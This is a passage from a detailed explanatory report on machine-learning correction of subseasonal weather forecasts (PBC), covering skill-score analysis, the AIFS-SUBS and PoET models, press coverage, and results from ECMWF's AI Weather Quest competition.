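About five-sixths of the test dates used 51 members and the rest 101, so the average loss of skill over the nine years is about 0.018. With Weigel's correction, raw rain skill rises from 0.023 to about 0.04, and the near-zero score after debiasing becomes about 0.02. The debiased rain forecasts seem to contain a little information, but counting noise roughly cancels its effect on the score.

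Which score to use depends on the question. Christopher Ferro of the University of Exeter and his coauthors point out that a reference forecast that accounts for ensemble size gives a fairer baseline, which is useful for comparing models. But anyone who receives a 51-member forecast also gets its noise, so the uncorrected score is right for judging the forecast as issued.

Could PBC's gain consist mostly of removing this noise? A correction can't recover the lost members, but it can reduce the damage by pulling the forecast toward climatology. Let s be the skill that a calibrated model would have with unlimited members and n the loss from counting noise, so that the model scores s − n. Multiplying every departure from climatology by the best weight, s/(s + n), raises the score by

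gain = n² / (s + n)

For raw rain forecasts, s is about 0.040 and n about 0.017, so the formula gives a gain of 0.005. PBC gained almost 0.05. For temperature, the formula gives less than 0.003, while PBC gained at least 0.018 over debiasing. Counting noise therefore explains only a small part of the improvement, and most of the improvement must come from correcting the model's own errors or from information that the ensemble lacks.

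### How much of the temperature skill is warming?

An ensemble may lack information about the warming trend, which makes warm quintiles more common than climatology implies. The 20-year baseline is centered ten and a half years before the target week, so at a warming rate of 0.3 °C per decade, the average target week is about 0.3 °C warmer than the baseline.

How much knowing this helps a forecaster depends on how variable the weather is. If weekly temperatures for a given time of year follow a bell curve, a forecast that knew only about the warming would score as follows:

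| Typical departure of a week from normal | RPSS from warming alone |
|---|---|
| 1 °C, as in much of the tropics | 0.05 |
| 2 °C | 0.014 |
| 3 °C, as in many middle-latitude regions | 0.006 |

An even mix of these three climates would give about 0.025, roughly a quarter to a third of the debiased forecasts' temperature skill of 0.07–0.10. The real figure could easily be half or twice as large, because the warming rate and the variability differ a lot from place to place.

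Published studies agree on the direction of the effect. In *Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill*, Wulff, Vitart and Domeisen (2022) created artificial pairs of forecasts and outcomes with trends of different strengths. Measured skill rose with the share of the variation that the trend explained, even when the forecasts got the trend partly wrong. They found the same effect in ECMWF's subseasonal forecasts, where it was strongest in the tropics. They also warn that scores based on categories such as quintiles need particular care, because the trend affects both the thresholds and the reference forecast.

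The choice of baseline also affects measured skill. In *Influence of Trends on Weeks 3-4 Temperature Prediction*, Cheng, Albers and colleagues compared three forecasts for the United States over 2017–2022: ECMWF's, a statistical model's, and one that repeated the average of the previous ten years. They concluded that a fixed 30-year baseline could inflate skill and that a sliding 20-year baseline reduces the problem. The PBC tests use a sliding 20-year baseline, so they already avoid most of this inflation.

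But some of the trend remains even with the sliding baseline. Cheng and colleagues found that the models did better on warm events than on cold ones, and that the ten-year average did poorly on cold events. A forecast that always leans warm would produce this pattern.

These points apply to the overall temperature score, but not necessarily to PBC's gain over debiasing, because the debiased forecasts also contain some of the warming. Each ECMWF forecast starts from today's warmer ocean and land, and ECMWF compares it with hindcasts that start from the conditions of past years. Warming would contribute to the gain only if ECMWF's model lost part of the trend by week 3 and PBC restored it.

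Steffen Tietsche of ECMWF and his coauthors found that the center's subseasonal hindcasts underestimate winter warming in the Eurasian Arctic at lead times beyond two weeks. PBC could correct this underestimate, since Debias++ and Persistence++ both learn how often each threshold has actually been exceeded.

Still, this probably accounts for only a minor part of the gain. The penalty for a missing trend grows with the square of the missing amount, so a model that missed half the warming would lose only a quarter of the trend's value. By the rough estimate above, that loss is about 0.006, compared with a gain of 0.018 or more. The model would have to miss nearly all of the trend for warming to explain most of the improvement. PBC also improved the pressure forecasts, which have no comparable trend to exploit.

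A simple, direct test would be to measure how far PBC beats a forecast that sets each quintile's probability to its recent frequency. Guan and colleagues did not include such a forecast among their baselines.

### What the press reported

When *Nature* published the work, several news reports went further than these results.

In the paper, the correction roughly doubled the average RPSS of ECMWF's AI model from 0.03. Lapointe (2026), in *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*, correctly attributed the doubling to the AI model, while Winn wrote for MIT that the technique doubled forecasting accuracy when the team applied it to a "gold-standard forecasting model". For the physics-based model, the gains over debiasing were 16–37% for temperature and pressure. Including rain brings the gain closer to a doubling, with the average over all six targets rising from about 0.06 to nearly 0.10.

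"Accuracy" is also a misleading word for RPSS, because doubling RPSS from 0.03 to 0.06 reduces the forecast's average error, as measured by the RPS, by about 3%. If a calibrated forecast were shaped like the earlier example, its most likely quintile would occur about 26% of the time at an RPSS of 0.03 and 29% at 0.06.

In the paper's results, ECMWF's debiased forecasts beat climatology for temperature and pressure over the same nine years, and its raw forecasts beat it for rain. This contradicts Winn's claim that the new forecasts beat climatological averages at this range "for the first time". A forecaster who used the debiased version for temperature and pressure and the raw version for rain would have had positive global skill for all three without machine learning.

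The claim may come from a narrower claim in the paper's introduction, where Guan and colleagues write that leading ensembles routinely do worse than climatology at the longer subseasonal lead times, especially outside the tropics. The global average can still be positive, because good scores in the tropics can outweigh bad ones elsewhere.

CBS News (2026), in *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts*, gave the range as "up to 6 weeks in advance". MIT lists CBS Boston's television report as *An accurate 6-week weather forecast?* The published scores cover days 19 to 32, so they stop about four and a half weeks ahead and leave out days 15 to 18, at the near end of the two-to-six-week range.

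The confusion is understandable because "subseasonal" refers to two to six weeks and the paper uses the term throughout. PBC could also be applied to weeks 5 and 6. ECMWF's model runs to day 46, and the team's 2023 method improved single-value forecasts for those weeks in the United States. But the signal weakens with time, so gains at week 4 may not carry over to week 6.

Chaos theory's two-week limit applies to the weather on a particular day, while PBC adjusts the odds for a weekly average. Paul (2026) mixes up these two kinds of forecast in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, which presents the work as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory. ECMWF's debiased forecasts also already had skill at this range, so some of the predictability there was visible before PBC.

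Judah Cohen's doubts about the two-week limit have somewhat encouraged this reading, but his explanation of the method is more modest. He told Lapointe that the tool corrects a model's systemic errors, which can turn an unskillful model into a skillful one. That matches the raw temperature and pressure results. Such a correction depends on the model having some signal of its own, beyond what PBC can learn from climate records and recent weather.

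Guan and colleagues describe PBC as a tool for processing forecasts after the model has run and say it should not replace work on better models.

### Reactions from other meteorologists

Meteorologists outside the team have welcomed the work. Ken Mahan of the *Boston Globe* called it "a tremendous breakthrough in the accuracy of longer range forecasting", according to MIT News' *Predicting the weather weeks in advance has always been a challenge*. Marshall Shepherd, who writes for *Forbes*, highlighted the tool's potential to extend predictability beyond two weeks, according to MIT News' summary in *A First Look At The U.S. Midterm Election Day Weather Forecast*.

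These comments are limited evidence because they come from journalism rather than separate tests of the method, and MIT selected them for its own news pages. Lapointe's article quotes nobody outside the team. ECMWF's staff know the forecasts best, but two of them are coauthors, so the center isn't independent either.

Forecasting offices could provide better evidence by trying PBC on their own problems. According to Cohen, Kenya's meteorological office is already experimenting with it to improve monsoon forecasts. That will be a demanding test, because good average performance worldwide doesn't guarantee useful rain forecasts in one region.

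## Correcting AI forecasts: AIFS-SUBS and PoET

PBC needs only a model's past probabilities and a record of the weather that followed, so it can correct a neural network's forecasts the same way it corrects a physics-based model's. Guan and colleagues tested it on AIFS-SUBS, which forecasts without physical equations, and on PoET, which corrects ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

### How AIFS-SUBS makes a forecast

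AIFS-SUBS is a neural network with about 230 million parameters. From the state of the atmosphere today and yesterday, it predicts the change over the next 24 hours:

tomorrow's state = today's state + network(today's state, yesterday's state, random noise)

Each step's result becomes the input for the next, and 42 daily steps reach the end of week 6. ECMWF adapted the network from a medium-range model with six-hour steps, which *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) had already found competitive at the subseasonal range. But six weeks take 168 six-hour steps (Schloer and colleagues say about 240), and each one adds some error. With daily steps, however, the model receives the weather at only one hour of the day, so it can't represent the daily cycle of heating and cooling.

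The model creates its ensemble by giving each member its own random noise, which slightly alters the calculation in each of the network's 16 central layers. Members that start from the same state can therefore diverge.

A network that learned to minimize squared error would ignore the noise, because a single average forecast has the lowest squared error. AIFS-SUBS instead learns from a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

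score = average distance from members to outcome − half the average distance between members

Suppose the outcome is 12 °C. Two members that both forecast 11 °C score 1 − 0 = 1, while members at 9 and 13 °C score 2 − 2 = 0. Spread doesn't always lower the score, since members at 14 and 18 °C score 4 − 2 = 2. If the members are generated independently, the network does best when they look like random draws from the same distribution as the real weather.

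The developers trained the network on ERA5 data from 1979–2024, except for 2007–2011, which they kept for testing. The network learned to forecast one day ahead first, then three days ahead. Training on longer forecasts did not improve it further. For real-time use, ECMWF also trained a version on its operational estimates of the current weather, but the PBC test used the version trained only on ERA5.

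### Skill and energy use beside the physics-based model

Over the five held-out years, AIFS-SUBS had smaller average errors than ECMWF's physics-based model for most quantities. From week 3 onward, the two had about the same probabilistic skill, though AIFS-SUBS was worse for tropical temperature in weeks 5 and 6. AIFS-SUBS has no ocean or land model, and its developers expect that adding these would help most in the tropics and over land.

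Its clearest advantage was in forecasting the cloud and rain of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, where it kept useful skill for 33 days, compared with 25 for the physics-based model. In one case from January 2009, half of its members predicted a sudden warming of the stratosphere that no member of the physics-based ensemble predicted. But five years contain few such events, and Schloer and colleagues warn that the 33-day result may depend on the period.

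A 46-day run of AIFS-SUBS uses about 200 times less energy than one of the physics-based model, but its forecasts are less detailed. AIFS-SUBS has 18 vertical levels and cells about 100 kilometers wide, while the physics-based model has 137 levels and 36-kilometer cells, which give it roughly 80 times as many points. Much of the energy saving therefore comes from the coarser grid, though AIFS-SUBS can still match the physics-based model's skill.

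Each run takes little computing, which makes larger ensembles practical, and Schloer and colleagues suggest about 1,000 members. Counting noise lowers RPSS by about 0.01 for a 100-member ensemble and about 0.001 for a 1,000-member ensemble, so going from 100 to 1,000 members would raise RPSS by about 0.009.

ECMWF announced on December 4, 2026, that it had begun running AIFS-SUBS experimentally in real time and had released the model's weights. Its forecast for Christmas week, made on November 29, leans toward temperatures about 1 °C above normal in most of Europe.

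### The 2025 test

Guan and colleagues ran 100-member AIFS-SUBS forecasts from every odd-numbered date in 2025 except the 31sts, 179 in total. The baseline was AIFS-SUBS with thresholds from its own hindcasts, so it already had a form of operational debiasing. The baseline's RPSS averaged 0.03 over temperature, rain and pressure in weeks 3 and 4, and PBC doubled that average.

In their April 2026 preprint, Guan and colleagues also described this result as a doubling, but they emphasized the largest gains. PBC tripled the skill for temperature in week 4 and for rain in week 3, and doubled it for pressure in week 4. These ratios depend heavily on the starting score. An increase from 0.01 to 0.03 triples the score but adds less skill than an increase from 0.05 to 0.10. The average over all six targets is a better summary.

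The baseline was slightly weaker than it could have been. Guan and colleagues calculated each set of thresholds from 200 hindcast values, while Schloer and colleagues pooled neighboring start dates to get 1,000. Sampling noise in the thresholds lowers skill by about 1/200, or 0.005, with 200 values and by about 0.001 with 1,000. Counting noise from the 100 members brings the baseline's total loss to about 0.015. By the formula applied earlier to ECMWF's rain forecasts, pulling the forecast toward climatology would recover only about 0.004 of that, so noise explains little of PBC's gain of 0.03.

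A more likely explanation is that AIFS-SUBS wasn't trained to forecast week 3. Its training penalized errors only up to three days ahead, not those that emerge only after 20 steps. Schloer and colleagues explain that training through long chains of steps takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable. PBC avoids this problem because it compares only the final probabilities with the outcomes. Guan and colleagues give separate results for Debias++ and Persistence++ on ECMWF's model and PoET but not on AIFS-SUBS, so it isn't clear which kind of correction helped AIFS-SUBS most.

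### How PoET corrects an ensemble

PoET stands for Post-processing Ensembles with Transformers. Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues (2023), in *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers*, introduced it for forecasts up to four days ahead. It corrects all members together:

1. Convolutional layers read each member's weather maps at several scales, so the correction in one place can depend on the weather around it.
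2. An attention layer measures how similar each member is to every other and turns the similarities into weights.
3. The network uses these weights to combine the members' departures from the ensemble average, and adds the result to each member.
4. Further layers turn each adjusted member back into a map.

The correction to an unusually warm member can therefore depend on how the other members are scattered. The output is a full set of weather maps that could serve as input to a flood model, for example. PBC produces only separate probabilities for each cell and week, so it doesn't give the probability that two neighboring regions will be wet at the same time.

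In the 2023 tests, PoET improved temperature forecasts by about 20% and rain forecasts by about 2%, as measured by CRPS. A much simpler method, which adjusts the ensemble's average and spread with three numbers per cell, also improved temperature forecasts by nearly 20%. The two methods helped in mostly the same places, which suggested to Ben Bouallègue and colleagues that PoET had largely learned each location's usual error. The simpler method did better in some areas, and they suggested that combining the two might improve forecasts further.

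For the subseasonal version, Guan and colleagues enlarged the network to about 27 million parameters and gave it weekly averages instead of values at single moments. They trained it on hindcasts for 2004–2022 and checked it on those for 2023. A network that predicted many quantities at once worked best for temperature and pressure, but one that predicted only rain gave better rain forecasts.

### The 2024 test

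PBC improved PoET's 2024 forecasts for all three quantities in both weeks:

| | PoET's RPSS | Gain with PBC | Approximate gain in RPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.03–0.04 | 68–98% | 0.02–0.04 |
| Pressure | 0.08–0.10 | 15–23% | 0.01–0.02 |
| Temperature | 0.16–0.19 | 5–7% | About 0.01 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Rain forecasts improved the most by either measure. The April preprint reported almost the same percentages. The small differences probably arise because it averaged the scores of individual dates instead of adding up the errors first.

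Running PoET's large network before PBC didn't always improve the forecasts. For rain in 2024, PBC scored higher when applied directly to ECMWF's ensemble than when applied to PoET, though for pressure, PoET followed by PBC did better.

### Why a small correction helps after a large network

PoET shares its weights across the whole map, so it can leave local errors for PBC to correct cell by cell. The 2023 maps show such errors in parts of South America, Africa and Australia, where PoET made temperature forecasts worse and an average error remained after its correction.

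PoET and PBC may also be trained to minimize different errors. The 2023 version of PoET minimized errors in degrees, so its training concentrated on places with variable weather. For example, an error equal to a quarter of the normal weekly variation is 1 °C where weeks typically vary by 4 °C, but 0.25 °C where they vary by 1 °C. Measured in degrees, the first error counts four times as much. PBC directly minimizes the RPS, which treats the two errors alike. Guan and colleagues say only that PoET minimizes "probabilistic forecasting error", so this difference may not apply fully to their version.

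Attention across members can also give the ensemble the wrong spread. In *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, Roberts (2026) trained a PoET network on ECMWF's weekly temperature forecasts, using nine members at a time. The network removed much of the average error, but the members' spread was about 20% larger than their typical error. When Roberts applied the network to 100 members and measured departures from normal, the corrected forecasts appeared worse than the originals.

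The CRPS example shows why this happens. Two members score zero if the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are. Members that share information can therefore move in opposite directions, which improves the score but makes the forecast less reliable. Members of AIFS-SUBS don't share information, so this can't happen.

A 20% excess in spread would put about 24% of forecasts in each outer quintile instead of 20%, and lower RPSS by roughly 0.005. Debias++ could remove this error by lowering the probability at the lowest threshold and raising it at the highest. This would gain about half as much as PBC did for temperature. It is uncertain whether the PoET version in the PBC test had this fault, because that depends on the exact loss. In Roberts's calculations, the unadjusted form of CRPS led to forecasts that varied too little instead.

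Persistence++ also adds information. PoET sees many quantities from ECMWF's forecast, but not whether recent weeks fell below each threshold.

PBC may have performed worse in these tests than it could have, because it learns from PoET's corrected hindcasts and PoET had already trained on nearly all of those years. Networks usually do better on their training data than on new data, so the hindcast errors were probably too small, leading PBC to give the forecasts too much weight. The same could apply to AIFS-SUBS, which had trained on 15 of the 20 hindcast years before 2025, although it learned to forecast only a few days ahead. Small hindcast ensembles have the opposite effect, leading Persistence++ to give forecasts too little weight.

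### What one year of forecasts can show

Each test covers a single year because the networks were trained on most of the earlier years. The 179 forecasts from 2025 overlap heavily, since a year contains only 52 separate weeks. ECMWF said in its announcement that a single year is not enough to fully assess AIFS-SUBS, because much of the skill at this range comes from events that occur only a few times a year.

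The gains are more reliable than the scores, because PBC and its baseline forecast the same weeks. PBC improved all six PoET targets, which is good evidence that it can improve a neural network's output. The rain gains are large enough that they are unlikely to disappear in another year, but the temperature gain of about 0.01 is less certain.

The models were tested in different years, so their scores can't be used to determine which is best. AIFS-SUBS averaged 0.03 in 2025, while debiased ECMWF averaged about 0.06 over 2016–2024, but the difference could come from the years. PoET's high scores for temperature may also partly reflect the year. 2024 was the warmest on record, so forecasts that leaned warm almost everywhere would have scored unusually well against a 20-year climatology.

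Researchers could test PBC on AIFS-SUBS over a longer period without waiting for more years to pass. AIFS-SUBS never trained on data from 2007–2011, and its hindcasts take little compute to produce, so researchers could apply PBC to those five years using only earlier hindcasts and observations.

### Other deep-learning corrections

Mengist and Seo (2026), in *Improving Subseasonal to Seasonal Global 2-m Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts*, corrected ECMWF's forecasts with a convolutional network called ResU-Net. Its design differs from PBC's in almost every respect:

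| | PBC | ResU-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the forecast | Share of members below each threshold | 22 predictors from the ensemble average |
| Observations of recent weeks | Yes | No |
| Weights | Separate for each cell | Shared across the map |
| Training loss | Squared error | Logarithmic |
| Output | Five ranges | Three ranges |
| Meaning of "week 3" | Days 19–25 | Days 15–21 |
| Test years for ECMWF's model | 2016–2024 | 2020 |

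ResU-Net raised the global RPSS for week 3 from 0.045 to 0.088 for temperature and from −0.004 to 0.035 for rain. These scores can't be compared directly with PBC's. Besides the differences in the table, Mengist and Seo used a different set of observations and compared their results with ECMWF's raw forecasts. Their week 3 also starts four days earlier, when forecasting is easier.

The main attraction of ResU-Net is that it draws on more information than PBC. To find out which inputs mattered, Mengist and Seo shuffled them one at a time and measured how much skill the network lost. Sea-surface temperature was among the most important for both temperature and rain in weeks 4 to 6. PBC can use ocean temperatures only indirectly, through their effect on ECMWF's forecast or the recent local weather.

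But ResU-Net receives only the ensemble average, so it has no information about whether the members agree. Mengist and Seo chose the average because the hindcasts have 11 members and the 2020 forecasts have 51. Averaging doesn't fully correct for this difference, since an average of 11 members is noisier than an average of 51, and the network may still learn to give the forecast too little weight. Its logarithmic loss also ignores the order of the ranges, so it penalizes a near miss as much as a large one.

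*QuantWeather* (2026) proposes building the probabilities for subseasonal rain into the forecasting model itself. It argues that corrections applied afterward depend on having past forecasts and can't influence what the model learns. PBC does have these limitations, but a separate correction can work with any model that has hindcasts, including one already corrected by another method such as ResU-Net.

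Mengist and Seo's training procedure would suit that combination well. They trained ten networks, each without a different pair of the 20 training years, so each of those years has forecasts from a network that didn't learn its weights from that year. If PBC were trained on those forecasts, it would learn from errors closer to the ones the network makes on new weather.

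## The real-time competition run by ECMWF

A live competition tests PBC more strictly than past weather data does, because entrants submit every forecast before anyone knows the outcome. ECMWF opened such a competition, the AI Weather Quest, on August 14, 2025. Anyone can enter machine-learning forecasts for weeks 3 and 4, and the World Meteorological Organization supports the competition as a pilot project.

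### The rules

Each week's forecast lead times start on a Thursday. Forecasts from the opening day covered the weeks starting Monday, September 1 (week 3) and Monday, September 8 (week 4). Teams submit quintile probabilities for temperature, rain and pressure. Talib and colleagues explain that ECMWF calculates the RPSS of these forecasts against ERA5T, a preliminary version of ERA5, and updates the public leaderboards every Friday.

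The first competition year had four 13-week periods, each with its own rankings. A team may enter up to three models, and ECMWF ranks it by its best one. The overall ranking averages the RPSS over the three quantities and includes only teams that consistently submitted forecasts for all three quantities throughout the period.

### How MicroEnsemble built its entry

Ten of the PBC paper's 13 authors competed as MicroEnsemble. They entered PBC applied to ECMWF's model as StillLearning, PoET as Huracan, and a combination of the two as MicroDuet.

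For MicroDuet, Guan and colleagues applied PBC to both ECMWF's model and PoET. They then considered three options for each quantity and lead time: use only the corrected ECMWF forecast, use only the corrected PoET forecast, or average the two equally. They kept whichever had the highest RPSS in 2024, and the choice came out the same for both weeks:

| | Weight on PBC-corrected ECMWF | Weight on PBC-corrected PoET |
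|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 50% | 50% |
| Rain | 100% | 0% |
| Pressure | 0% | 100% |

With only three options per target, the team had little room to overfit to 2024. But the choice affects how directly the competition tests PBC. MicroDuet's rain forecasts don't use the neural network, PoET, so the rain results test PBC directly. Its pressure forecasts use both, and PBC added only 15–23% to PoET's pressure skill in the 2024 test, so a first place for pressure is partly due to PoET.

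The team's questionnaire on ECMWF's website describes MicroDuet more loosely, as an ensemble of Huracan and StillLearning. If that were literally true, the PoET half would have had no PBC correction. The paper's account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

### First place in September–November 2025

MicroDuet placed first for all three quantities at both lead times. It beat the entries of 34 other teams, including three versions of ECMWF's AI model. It also beat the physics-based models of six forecasting centers: ECMWF and the national agencies of the United States, Canada, Russia, South Korea and Japan.

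According to ECMWF's slides, 35 teams took part, but only 13 qualified for the overall ranking, and almost a third of the team leaders were students. Counting only each team's best model, just five models beat climatology at both lead times, according to Talib and colleagues.

The six first places also overlap as evidence, because the two lead times shared 12 of their 13 target weeks. The target weeks ran from September 1 to November 24 for week 3 and from September 8 to December 1 for week 4. A model that suited that fall's weather would have done well at both lead times.

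MicroDuet's lead was largest for rain, where it scored 0.06–0.07 while all six centers' models scored below zero. But those models had gone through operational debiasing, which removes nearly all the rain skill of ECMWF's forecasts, so beating them for rain is less impressive than it sounds.

The average of the six centers' forecasts is a better benchmark. Its rain skill was positive, about half of MicroDuet's in week 3 (roughly 0.03) and a third in week 4 (roughly 0.02).

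Averaging six forecasts that are each worse than climatology can produce one that is better, because their errors partly cancel. Suppose a forecast with exactly the right odds would score 0.04, and each center's errors lower its score by 0.06, to −0.02. If the six sets of errors are independent, the average loses only a sixth as much, or 0.01, and scores 0.03. Real models share some of their errors, so the benefit is usually smaller.

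PBC could also take this average as its input. This might combine the two kinds of improvement, but it would require matching hindcasts from all six centers.

MicroDuet's live rain score closely matches the earlier tests, and this is the most useful result for judging PBC. PBC scored about 0.07 for rain when Guan and colleagues applied it to ECMWF's forecasts for 2016–2024, and it scored 0.06–0.07 in the live competition, where it forecast weather that had not yet happened. If the researchers had tuned their design too closely to past data, the live score should have been clearly lower. The comparison is inexact because the live test covered one season and used 101 ensemble members, while most of the earlier forecasts had 51.

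### How much 13 weeks can show

Scores at this range vary a lot from week to week. ECMWF's slides show the scores of Fahamu, a team at a regional climate center in Kenya that ran a version of ECMWF's medium-range AI model. Over ten scored weeks, the scores for its week 3 pressure forecasts ranged from −0.13 to 0.20, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the weeks are independent, a 13-week average with this much variation will typically differ from the long-run average by about 0.025.

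Comparing two models over the same weeks is more precise. If their weekly scores varied this much and had a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their 13-week averages would typically be off by about 0.011. In the nine-year test, PBC improved on debiased ECMWF's pressure scores by 0.01 to 0.035. One 13-week period is therefore enough to detect the larger gains but could easily miss the smaller ones.

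### The close finish in December–February

MicroEnsemble also led the overall rankings for December 2025 to February 2026 at both lead times. ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026) lists six other teams that beat climatology. Eighteen teams qualified for the ranking, up from 13. Guan and colleagues report that MicroDuet was the only entry to beat the six-center average for all three quantities. They don't claim that it won every category again.

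In a press release, ECMWF (2026) described MicroEnsemble as finishing "just above" LP, Lu Peng's one-person team. LP came second for week 3 and third for week 4. In week 3, LP's scores for the three quantities average 0.067, compared with 0.044 for ECMWF's debiased model. If MicroDuet finished only just ahead, Lu achieved most of the same improvement with a far simpler method. He said his rain method took fewer than 100 lines of extra code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

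This suggests that much of the available gain in the average score comes from correcting the rain forecasts properly, which even a simple method can do. PBC is still needed, because LP's pressure forecasts did worse than ECMWF's at both lead times, while MicroDuet improved on ECMWF's model for every variable.

### The test over 26 weeks

To see whether MicroDuet's lead over ECMWF's debiased model could be luck, Talib and colleagues combined the two periods. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows for each quantity and lead time:

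1. Subtract ECMWF's score from MicroDuet's in each of the 26 weeks.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their sign, from 1 for the smallest to 26 for the largest.
3. Add up the ranks of the weeks that MicroDuet won.

The ranks add up to 351. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any week, and the ranks of MicroDuet's winning weeks would total about 175. A total of 253 or more would be significant at the 5% level. MicroDuet could reach this by winning 19 of the 26 weeks, if its wins and losses were of similar size. Using ranks prevents one or two extreme weeks from deciding the result.

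MicroDuet's advantage was significant for all three quantities at both lead times. The test is cleaner than one on twice-weekly forecasts because the target weeks don't overlap, but it still treats neighboring weeks as independent. If the differences in neighboring weeks had a correlation of 0.3, the 26 weeks would hold about as much information as 14 independent ones.

Guan and colleagues write that ECMWF recognized MicroDuet as the only submission with a significant advantage on all six targets. Talib and colleagues' chart compares only the best model of each type with ECMWF's, so another correction of ECMWF's forecasts, such as StillLearning, might also have met that standard. Talib and colleagues also picked the best models using the same weeks as the test, which slightly favors the winners.

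### Which kinds of model beat ECMWF's

Talib and colleagues sort the entries into three main types. Data-driven models forecast without physics-based input, post-processing models correct a physics-based forecast, and hybrid models combine physics-based forecasts with past observations in one machine-learning system. About half of the models with complete submissions were data-driven.

The best model of each type forecast rain better than ECMWF's. For temperature and pressure, only post-processing gave a consistently significant improvement. Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026), in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*, reach the same conclusion and add that many of the strongest systems combine machine learning with physics-based forecasts.

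In December 2025, ECMWF's organizers reported that an average of AI models had outperformed an average of physics-based ones for every quantity and lead time, with large gains in the tropics. The competition's AI category includes systems that start from ECMWF's physics-based forecast. When Talib and colleagues separated these from the other AI systems, they found that much of the advantage depended on having that forecast to correct.

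### How the leading rivals work

CMAandFDU, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, came second in September–November. Its three entries show the range of approaches:

- Fengshun is a neural network that learned from ERA5 and outputs the quintile probabilities directly. It needs no hindcasts to set its thresholds, which makes it easy to update, but the team considers its scores relatively limited.
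- FengshunAdjust combines three AI models: the original, one trained with the CRPS, and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a weather map step by step.
- FengshunHybrid adds ECMWF's physics-based forecasts to FengshunAdjust.

The hybrid beat FengshunAdjust in week 3 but did worse in week 4. A likely reason is that ECMWF's forecast still adds useful information in week 3, but by week 4 its errors can outweigh that information if the hybrid gives it too much weight. The team described how to balance the two sources as an open problem. A regression like Persistence++ could estimate the balance for each grid cell, with the AI and physics-based probabilities as separate inputs.

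The developers also reported that FengshunAdjust's pressure score dropped sharply in two of the weeks and that its rain forecasts were too blurred. They planned to use ECMWF's more current estimates of the weather as a starting point instead of ERA5, and to train the model on weeks 1 to 4 rather than only weeks 3 and 4.

LP's entry, LPM, is Lu's blend of two sets of probabilities from ECMWF's forecasts, one with hindcast thresholds and the other with observed thresholds. It subtracts the model's recent average error for temperature and pressure, but not for rain.

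ECMWF itself enters three versions of its AI model in the competition. The best, AIFShera, was the top data-driven entry over the first two periods. ECMWF's team placed third for week 3 and fourth for week 4 in December–February.

### New leaders in spring 2026

ECMWF's *MAM leaderboards are out!* reports that CLINT, a team from the Climate Data Factory, Italy's CMCC Foundation and the University of Alcalá in Spain, had taken the lead for week 3 on the first leaderboard of the March–May period. After the period ended, ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* listed CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers presenting on June 18. MicroEnsemble, which had presented at both earlier webinars, was not among them.

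The team explained in its questionnaire that "an issue with input data sources" led it to submit "sub-optimal forecasts" that spring, and didn't specify the fault. Other participants discussed long delays in retrieving subseasonal forecasts from ECMWF's database in April, but it isn't clear whether the two problems were connected.

The list of presenters doesn't establish MicroDuet's rank, because ECMWF might have passed over a high-scoring team for the sake of variety. In January, the competition's advisory board warned that featuring the same teams repeatedly could become dull, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026). Still, ECMWF invited CMAandFDU back, and MicroEnsemble reports that its forecasts suffered, so MicroDuet probably lost its lead.

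A data fault doesn't show that the correction itself stopped working, but it matters to users because PBC applies its learned weights to whatever probabilities it receives and has no step for recognizing bad input. A forecasting center running PBC on its own model would have more control over the data than an outside team does, but it would still need to check the data for faults.

Guan and colleagues leave the spring period, when the live system performed poorly, out of their paper. The competition results in the revised version end in February, although it cites news reports that they consulted in July 2026, after the spring awards. The team's own summary, MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest*, also covers only the first two periods.

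### The full year and the current period

The fourth period, June–August, completed the first year. ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) lists three teams, CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT, as presenters at the annual awards on September 24. It doesn't rank them or show where MicroDuet finished in the summer or over the year.

The competition continued through a bridge period from September to November 2026, and MicroEnsemble started a thread on ECMWF's forum in October to share its approach and code. Forecasts for a new December–February period began in November. That period's 13 target weeks run to the end of February, so its final ranking can't come before March 2027.

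ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) found that new models explained much of the increase in entries that beat climatology during the first period. Among models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number beating climatology stayed fairly stable. ECMWF's organizers had attributed the increase to model development, and the analysis followed a question from an advisory board member about how much of it came from new participants. The new names in spring therefore don't necessarily mean that other teams had improved their models and caught up.

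The same analysis found especially high skill during the current El Niño–La Niña event and recent heat waves. Comparing scores from different periods is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model has improved.

### One score for the whole globe

The advisory board also recommended a warning on the leaderboards that no single measure fully describes a model's performance. ECMWF explains in its draft that a global average RPSS does not show how well a model performs in a particular region or for a particular use. For example, MicroDuet led the global ranking for the winter, but AIFShera scored relatively well in three regional cold spells in January 2026.

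The draft also warns that machine-learning systems may not keep different quantities physically consistent. MicroDuet clearly has this risk because it corrects ECMWF's rain forecasts and PoET's pressure forecasts separately. It could raise the forecast probability of both a very wet week and unusually high pressure in the same place, a combination that is often unlikely. RPSS would not penalize this inconsistency because it scores each quantity separately.

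The next competition year should make some of these weaknesses easier to see. ECMWF (2026) plans to add regional scores and to release forecasts as soon as each submission window closes, instead of after the 13-week period. It is also adding forecasts of tropical storm days and of the phase of the Madden–Julian Oscillation. PBC would need changes to forecast the oscillation's phase, because the phases form a cycle with no lowest or highest phase from which to build cumulative probabilities.

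### The overlap between organizers and competitors

Two of the PBC paper's authors, Joshua Talib and Jakob Schloer, work at ECMWF. Talib helps run the competition and was lead author of the analysis that found MicroDuet's advantage significant. Schloer coauthored that analysis and leads ECMWF's competing AI team. Neither belongs to MicroEnsemble, but both contributed code to the PBC paper. The paper declares no competing interests beyond listing the authors employed by Microsoft. Two MicroEnsemble members, Jonathan Weyn and Soukayna Mouatadid, have also served on the advisory board, as has Bo Lu of the rival team CMAandFDU.

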